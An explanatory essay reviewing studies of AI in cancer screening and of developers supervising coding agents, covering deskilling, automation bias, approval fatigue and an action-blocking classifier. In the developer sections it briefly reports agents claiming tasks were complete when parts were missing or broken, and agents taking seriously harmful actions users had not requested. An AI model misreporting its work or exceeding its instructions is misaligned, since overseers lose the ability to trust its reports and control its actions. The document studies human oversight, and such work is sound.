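In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel, looks for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) and removes them. AI software draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a growth. In mammography, radiologists look for breast cancer on X-ray images, and a program can mark suspicious areas or rate the whole image. The doctor makes the decision in both cases. The software filters information as a planner's software does, by directing the doctor's attention to some places rather than others, although these doctors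 don't draw up plans.

Doctors who screen for cancer do the same task thousands of times. A laboratory examines the tissue they remove, and cancer registries record which patients later developed cancer. A hospital can also switch the AI off for some patients and compare the results.

Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor misses, so hospitals use an indirect measure, the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. If two doctors have similar patients and one finds adenomas in 30% of them and the other in 20%, the second is probably missing some. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) note in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. But the measure is crude, because finding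 one tiny adenoma in a patient counts the same as finding five large ones.

### AI-free colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. Their equipment switched it on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers studied patients who came because of symptoms, for follow-up or for other diagnostic reasons, rather than for routine screening.

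They compared AI-free colonoscopies from about three months before the centres introduced AI with those from about three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 at each centre, while the doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. After the researchers adjusted for patients' sex, whether they were over 60, whether they had alarming symptoms such as bleeding, and differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before AI. Applied to the original rate of 28.4%, that would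 be a fall to about 21.5%, so the adjustment did not reduce the effect.

The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy in both periods. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. If they missed more growths in the second period, these were probably mostly small, but the study had too few advanced adenomas and cancers to detect a moderate change.

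### Other explanations for the fall

The study was not randomised, and more than the software changed between the two periods. The centres did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Rosenbluth suggests in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that doctors with so many more patients may have paid less attention to each one. But Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list. Some of the extra diagnostic colonoscopies must have replaced screening ones, so the figures don't show how much busier the doctors were. People from the waiting list may also have had fewer adenomas.

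The researchers point out that the second group of patients included more men and more people who had sedation, which would normally raise the detection rate. But these patients were also slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which would lower it. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from everyone else, so it could have missed part of this difference.

The fall was also very uneven. The rate for the five women among the endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Similarly, the two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones, with or without AI. This could explain why rates fell so much further for some doctors and centres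 than for others, but it explains the overall fall only if the first period was unusually good for the centres as a whole, which a single three-month baseline can't show.

The results from the days when the AI was on are more puzzling. On those days the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is less than they had found with no AI at all a few months earlier (though after adjustment this difference was not statistically significant). A separate trial of the same device had raised detection by about 20% relative to colonoscopy without it. If the device worked as well here, then without it the doctors would have found adenomas in about

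25.3% ÷ 1.2 ≈ 21% of these patients,

close to the 22.4% they found on AI-free days. Something seems to have lowered detection on both kinds of day. The patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more hurried. It is also possible that the doctors had begun to look less carefully every day, and that the AI made up for part of this when it was on. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation of this last kind, but their data fit the others equally well.

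The researchers argue against the suggestion that skills simply drifted over time, because experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. That is reasonable, but it also makes it surprising that AI could erode almost three decades of skill so quickly. A change in attention is more believable. The researchers cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to display a box may keep waiting for one when working without AI.

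In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the findings more favourably. They suggest that doctors who leave detection to a reliable tool may put their effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden stretches of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. Their point is fair, but better exposure of the bowel wall should itself have raised detection, and detection fell.

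In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and said trials must now determine whether the effect is real.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

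| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it. Among the experienced doctors, three did better in the last phase than in the first and three did worse, as one would expect if there had been no real change.

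The Norwegian study is good evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill, but a moderate loss remains possible. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a 24% reduction in the odds of finding a polyp, equivalent to a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. The study also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it could have failed to detect the same problem as in Poland if the Polish doctors were missing mainly small adenomas.

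Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may also differ because the Polish doctors still used AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. A habit of relying on the AI's boxes might fade once doctors no longer see them.

The third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), fits that explanation less well. It covered a single centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. As in Poland, colonoscopies without AI took place alongside AI-assisted ones, yet detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*,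 an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the system.

Of the three studies, only the Polish one found a loss, and that loss has other plausible explanations, so the study does not prove that AI makes endoscopists worse. AI may still have a short-term effect on attention. A randomised trial could settle this by giving AI to some doctors but not others, then testing all of them without it.

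### What AI adds to colonoscopy

There is much stronger evidence that AI helps doctors find adenomas while it is switched on. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes two randomised trials. Detection rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one, with 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other, with 1,058. *Colorectal Cancer*, a general review of the disease, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 28 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 20% in relative terms and reduced the share of missed adenomas by 55%.

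Budzyń and colleagues argue that such trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors who use it for half of their patients may become less careful with the other half. Dominitz and colleagues largely avoided this problem by randomly choosing which American veterans' hospitals would receive the devices and comparing them with hospitals that had not yet received any. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The doctors at the comparison hospitals could not have lost skill by using a device they didn't have, so a benefit of about five percentage points appears to be real. The researchers say the effect on the doctors' own skills is still undetermined.

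The benefit to patients is less certain, because many of the additional adenomas are tiny and might never have become dangerous. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres that already performed well, found that AI did not significantly raise the detection rate. AI increased the number of adenomas found, but most of the extra ones were very small. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that doctors using AI also remove 11% to 39% more polyps that turn out to be harmless, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

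One large analysis of American health records is more encouraging. Patients who had an AI-assisted colonoscopy developed cancer before their next examination at nearly half the rate of earlier patients, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026). But colonoscopy may also have improved in other ways over the same period.

### The Swedish mammography trial

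Mammography has better evidence on later patient outcomes than colonoscopy does. In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program rated each mammogram's risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

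*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of a woman's last one.

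| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. This gain is larger and better tested than any from the planning programs.

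Interval cancers matter because they include those that screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.41). The trial met its goal of showing that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening (338 compared with 262), but the women screened with AI had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Most of the other 65 or so cancers would presumably either have been found at a later screening, so the women gained earlier treatment, or never have caused trouble, so the women were treated unnecessarily. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure this kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

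In MASAI, two radiologists read every mammogram under the old system, but with AI most mammograms were read by only one, who could see what the program had marked. The trial's good results suggest that the program is a capable replacement for the second reader in these clinics. But if it begins to miss a certain kind of cancer, for example after a clinic buys new X-ray machines, fewer people will be able to notice.

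### Radiologists and deliberately wrong ratings

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment on how radiologists respond when a program is wrong. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

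| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the ratings wrong.

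The figures overstate the danger in some respects. All the radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so there is no unaided score for comparison. A rating one step from the correct one counts as a mistake, although it would not always change what happens to the patient. A system that is wrong on 30% of images is also much worse than anything a clinic would knowingly use.

The experimenters chose the ratings that radiologists believed came from AI, so the experiment's age matters less than it would if it had tested a real system. But radiologists may respond to such advice differently now that they have experience with real systems. Newer evidence reviewed by Sánchez suggests that the problem persists. Readers' accuracy also dropped sharply when an AI system missed a cancer, and doctors trained in how AI works were still misled by a language model's mistakes. Sánchez regards these findings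 as signals from single or limited studies rather than as established effects.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Diagnosing a patient from a written case is more like planning than spotting a polyp is, so the large gains from AI in screening may not carry over to planners.

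Interviews with endoscopists suggest how both mistakes arise. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI for colonoscopy. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert, including those for tiny polyps of little importance. Mid-career doctors looked for themselves first and used the AI as a safety net. Most late-career doctors found the false alarms distracting and switched the AI off, though some tried it again every few months. The sample is too small to establish a pattern, but the interviews fit both the mammography experiment, in which the least experienced readers followed wrong ratings most often, and the Norwegian study, in which experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI.

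### Doctors who train with AI from the start

All of the Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before AI was introduced. A doctor who trains with AI from her first day risks never acquiring that skill. The deskilling studies provide little evidence about this risk, because Okumura and colleagues excluded beginners, and the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study and about 100 more without AI in its first phase.

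The Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, and as a group they seemed to keep more than half of that gain after the researchers took the AI away. But the doctors who did most of the colonoscopies in the last phase had found more polyps than the others from the start. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the group's final performance was almost the same as at the start. The AI had apparently helped them find polyps without teaching them to find more on their own, although several of them did so few colonoscopies in the last phase that the study could have missed a modest improvement.

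Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, addressed the question more directly by comparing the later, independent work of doctors trained with AI with that of doctors trained conventionally. They concluded that training with AI improved the quality of later colonoscopies. This is possible, since the AI's box around a flat, pale growth shows a beginner something she might not have recognised. However, the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so differences in their talent or teachers could explain the result.

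In an exchange of letters about the Polish study, two Israeli gastroenterologists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, worried that trainees who look for the boxes AI draws on the screen may never learn to search the bowel wall systematically, as good endoscopists do. They also worried about serrated polyps, which are harder to see and which AI is less helpful in finding. Budzyń and colleagues replied that there is too little evidence about trainees to draw a conclusion, and that trials are needed.

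A hospital could run a trial without waiting ten years. It could randomly assign new trainees to learn with AI, without it, or alternating between the two, and then test them all without AI after their first 300 colonoscopies.

### Testing doctors without the software

Some doctors question whether the loss of an old skill matters. Robert Wachter, head of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that new technology has often made skills obsolete without doing harm. Few doctors today could examine a heart as their predecessors did before the stethoscope. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, replied that AI is different because it needs people to supervise it over the long term. A program's performance can deteriorate as patients and equipment change after developers train it.

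Ahmad has the better argument as long as doctors are responsible for noticing such changes. Sánchez cites a program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when an independent test found it performed poorly. Nobody can broadly replace a doctor's own judgement as a check on a program until something else, such as a second program or a regular audit, checks it equally well.

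Most proposals for preserving that judgement involve periods without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have regular AI-free sessions and structured tests of competence. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule AI-free practice for everyone, in routine work or in simulation, much as airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand.

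But ordinary detection rates are a poor way to test one doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 825 AI-free colonoscopies from her before and another 825 after. Most of the Norwegian doctors did between 80 and 300 in each phase. Testing a radiologist is even harder, because she has to read about 5,000 mammograms to see 30 cancers. Switching AI off for colonoscopies would also mean finding an adenoma in about five fewer patients out of every hundred, if the American veterans' hospitals are typical.

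Testing doctors on recorded cases would avoid both problems. Every doctor could review the same colonoscopy videos or mammograms, chosen to contain a known number of growths or cancers, and no patient would go without AI. Although a poor score would be a clear warning, a good score would not guarantee careful routine work, because the test leaves out how well an endoscopist handles the camera and people probably concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

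A hospital could also use the same recordings to test oversight directly, by including some with wrong or missing AI marks and counting how many of these errors each doctor catches. New doctors should take the AI-free test at the end of their training and again every few years. Without that first score, a hospital that finds a weak endoscopist ten years later can't tell whether she lost the skill or never had it.

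## Software developers supervising AI agents

A software developer who gives a task to an AI agent may never look at most of the code involved, whereas a trainee doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy still has to look at the bowel wall to steer the camera. The agent reads the existing program, proposes a plan, makes the changes, runs tests and asks for approval at some steps. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of developers using such agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, although the later survey was smaller.

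### What is left for the developer

Suppose a developer asks an agent to stop an online shop from sometimes charging customers twice. The agent finds the payment code, works out where the second charge comes from, proposes a repair and carries it out. The four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting what to do and carrying out the decision. The agent does nearly all of the first two and most of the last. The developer sets the goal, accepts or changes the plan, approves some of the agent's commands and reviews the result. She therefore keeps much of the third stage, but in selecting what to do she often relies on an analysis she didn't make.

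Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A language model counted these decisions from transcripts, so the counts may miss choices that never came up in the conversation.

Knowledge of the subject still helped. When a session ran into trouble, people who seemed to be novices at the task gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. This knowledge didn't have to be about programming, since people in other occupations succeeded nearly as often as software professionals. But the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which could make the link between them look stronger than it is.

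Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers and sorted their work with agents into seven activities: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, instructing the agent, fixing code by hand and updating the agent's standing instructions. Of these, only fixing code by hand consists of writing code. The researchers also found, in online discussions, that developers put much of their effort into planning and hand some of the supervision to other agents.

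After this effort on the plan, developers can come to rely on it instead of checking what the agent did. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. Several treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. But a plan shows only what the agent was going to do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

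Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code looked legitimate, though they admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

### Learning a new library with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people learn when AI helps them with unfamiliar code. They did the work at Anthropic but recruited 52 developers from a crowdworking platform, more than half of whom had programmed for at least seven years. The developers had to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Trio lets a program do other work while it waits for something, such as a file.

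Half of the developers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write full solutions to both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The quiz covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

The group with AI was not significantly faster (p = 0.39), although all 26 members finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01), a difference of about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own. Finding errors is also the skill a developer needs most when reviewing an agent's code.

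Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant, with very different results.

| What participants did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
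| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33% and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%, roughly level with the group that had no AI, so the whole loss came from half of the AI users. This doesn't establish that asking for explanations lets a developer keep learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that participants chose how to use the assistant. A curious developer may both ask about concepts and do well on quizzes, and the 86% score comes from only two people.

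The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model, but its age matters less than usual because the model could already solve both tasks. A present-day agent would probably save more time. Shen and Tamkin expect that it would also reduce learning more, since people seemed to think about the task while they worked out what to ask. They did not test this in the trial or retest the developers a month later.

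Other studies of learning disagree about the average effect. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI finished one task in about half the time but did worse on two later quizzes. Immediately afterwards, 48% of them could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of students without AI. This suggests that many had not read the line closely, although people can also be expected to forget a line they didn't write. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), however, Contractor and Reyes found in a supervised experiment with 211 people that access to AI raised scores on a later test taken without AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller gain remained after a week.

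Differences in how people used AI help reconcile these results. Contractor and Reyes found gains mainly among people who had the AI explain things, while those who used it to produce text lost their gains once it was gone. A similar split appears among competitive programmers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a practice site and linked signs of AI use to slower growth in skill, except among those who had reached elite contests. Self-selection weakens all of these comparisons, as it does the table. A better trial would randomly assign how people use AI, for example by giving one group an assistant that explains but doesn't write code.

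In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Pilots do something similar when they switch off the autopilot on a quiet approach, and both practices depend on having time to spare.

### Approving 97% of requests

By default, Claude Code originally asked users for approval before each action, such as running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. This doesn't show that they were careless, since a perfectly attentive developer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

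Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through a classifier, a program that blocks actions it classifies as destructive or irreversible. The table divides the 1,053 commands by what the classifier and the testers did.

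| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands and missed 116. Testers refused only six of those 116 (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, so a company that used both could not rely on the person to catch what the program missed.

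The experiment probably makes developers look worse than they are. The testers were working in an environment built for the study, where deleting a database would have had no consequences for them. The 89% is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, since a program that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from August 2026. Auto mode replaces most approval requests.

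Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people working on important live systems may have preferred to approve each step by hand. Anthropic still recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes to such systems.

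### Careful with code, less careful with commands

An approved command can do harm that a review of the finished code won't reveal. For example, an agent might read a file of passwords or delete a backup while correctly fixing a bug. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how they reviewed an agent's code and how they approved its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the others, 67% said so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

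Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of any. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more problems and see more approval requests.

The survey data are self-reported, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, most of them because people had answered implausibly fast. But the survey supports the same conclusion as Anthropic's experiment, which has different weaknesses.

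In the survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. They rated understanding code they hadn't written as the most demanding task. More than two-thirds agreed that they couldn't read code line by line as fast as agents produce it.

### Have experienced users stopped checking?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.

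Anthropic reads the two figures together as a change of method, in which beginners approve each step and experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in automatic approval alone would suggest that experience makes people complacent, as it seemed to do for some airline pilots.

The data fit this reading but don't prove it. They are averages, so the people who approve everything may not be the people who interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. About 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, they stop the agent to inform or correct it in about 3% of turns.

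Other evidence is mixed on whether developers watch the agent as it works. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched its output and intervened when needed. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched in real time, although those interviews date from the summer of 2025, when the developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it with other safeguards, and found none.

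Both readings seem to be partly right. Developers have largely stopped checking individual commands, but they still check whether the agent is doing what they wanted. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. In the survey, the most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned a risky command.

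That is a sensible way to divide limited attention if something else checks the commands. It is also more encouraging than the behaviour of the pilots who accepted a computer's route after a glance at the map. However, a developer may reject a plan only because they want a small change, and nobody has reported how many of the bad plans were among the 39%.

### Does overseeing agents wear people out?

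Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are more pessimistic in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can follow them. The person has to judge these while doing her own work, so she tires and approves without reading. The agent also does the work that used to keep her judgement in practice, as Bainbridge described. Finally, they argue that if companies train their models on users' approvals, the training will reward plans that are easy to approve, which will make careless approval more common.

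The first part of this argument has good support. The testers' refusal rate fell from 17% to 5% within a session. Fatigue would produce such a drop, and so would habit, since people who see dozens of harmless requests come to expect another.

The claim about lost judgement has much less evidence behind it. Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of other kinds of work, developers' own accounts, and an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote. None of these tested how well experienced developers find errors before and after a year of using agents. Shen and Tamkin's trial is about failing to acquire a skill, and its session of about an hour was too short to show the loss of one. Mitchell and colleagues present the last step of their argument as a warning about what could happen.

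They answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to read, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt, and the experienced users in Anthropic's data may be an example of people adapting. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. They partly agree, but think a better interface alone cannot fully solve the fatigue of approving requests over a long session, or a mismatch between what the user can do and how the system works.

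The slogan's weakness doesn't undermine their practical proposals. They want employers to give people regular work without AI, enforce breaks, and plant known errors in agents' output to see who notices. They also recommend limiting what an agent may do without permission and having software check whatever doesn't need human judgement. Auto mode does some of this, so the company and its critics agree more here than the article's title suggests.

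### A claimed threshold for planning with AI

Software teams have to plan who does what, in what order and with what risks. Caraeni, Shick and Lan (2026), in *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams*, claim that handing this planning to AI does harm past a threshold, which is crossed when the AI identifies the risks as well as doing estimates and formatting. The team then receives a finished plan without having thought about what could go wrong.

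Three teams of six at a digital agency each built the same web page over six weeks. One team followed a plan made entirely by Claude, one planned without AI, and one started from Claude's plan but had to hold a meeting to find risks missing from it.

| | AI's plan | Team's own plan | AI's plan and a team meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 0.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Risks listed in advance | 4 | 11 | 13 |
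| Problems that nobody had listed | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Work that had to be redone | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Total cost | $4,229 | $4,879 | $4,272 |

An overlooked incompatibility between two pieces of software in the AI's plan caused most of the damage. The team using that plan spent 7.2 hours undoing finished work. The team that planned by itself had foreseen the problem and spent 1.5 hours checking for it.

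This account of one project is believable, but only one team used each method. Any difference between the teams, such as one developer having met that incompatibility before, would look like an effect of the planning. Caraeni and colleagues report significance tests that treat each team's three two-week periods as separate observations, which doesn't solve the problem. They also designed the third method after seeing the results of the first two, so it had an advantage.

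The experiment did not establish how much of the planning a team can give the AI before results get worse. Finding that threshold would require increasing the AI's share a little at a time, with several teams at each step. Comparing three arrangements can show at most that one is better than another. The meeting made the combined method only $43 more expensive than the AI's plan alone, so a company could try it without waiting for better evidence.

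### Misjudging the time

People may also leave too little time for checking because they overestimate how much time AI saves. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 American adults to predict how long it would take to do simple tasks such as finding spelling errors or summarising an article. Another 836 people did the tasks, some with a chat assistant and some without.

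The predictions for working alone were accurate to within about three seconds on average. With AI, the tasks took almost a minute longer than predicted. AI saved no time overall, though it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. It made the work feel easier, which may explain the underestimate, because people seem to take low effort as a sign of speed.

The participants were not developers, and the tasks were so small that typing a request could take longer than answering the question. Supervising an agent that works for an hour on a large repair is different. Yu and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment by Becker and others in which AI slowed programmers down by 19%, although they had expected it to speed them up. Those tools are now well out of date, but programmers may continue to overestimate how much time AI saves them even after the slowdown disappears. A developer who thinks the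 agent has saved her an afternoon may promise that time to someone else before she has reviewed the code.

### What companies ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, asks Claude to respect people's own reasoning and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want a lesson in how to write it. The case is different if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities. OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, has listed human agency as one of five values since a revision in October 2026.

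The test of what someone would endorse works well for a developer who just wants the double charges to stop, but less well for a junior developer with a deadline. She may be glad to have the finished code today and regret it in two years, when her employer expects her to review payment software. The agent usually can't tell which developer it is working for, but her manager can, and could use the agent's standing instructions to have it explain its choices or leave certain tasks to her.

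Even if an agent values encouraging independent thinking or is instructed to do so, that doesn't determine how much of a plan it should show the developer. The agent could respect her right to decide and still give her a plan that leaves her no decisions to make.

### A plan that shows what it leaves out

The plan for the online shop could be one sentence: give each order a number and refuse a second payment with the same number. This sounds like exactly what the developer asked for, and she would probably approve it. A fuller version might look like this.

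| Part of the plan | What the developer reads |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Give each order a number and refuse a second payment with the same number |
| Rejected option | Switch off the "pay" button after one click; this would not stop the phone app from sending a payment again after a lost connection |
| Rejected option | Have the payment company filter out duplicates; this needs a change to the shop's account |
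| Assumption | Each order has exactly one payment |
| Not opened | The code for refunds; the finance team's notes on deposits |

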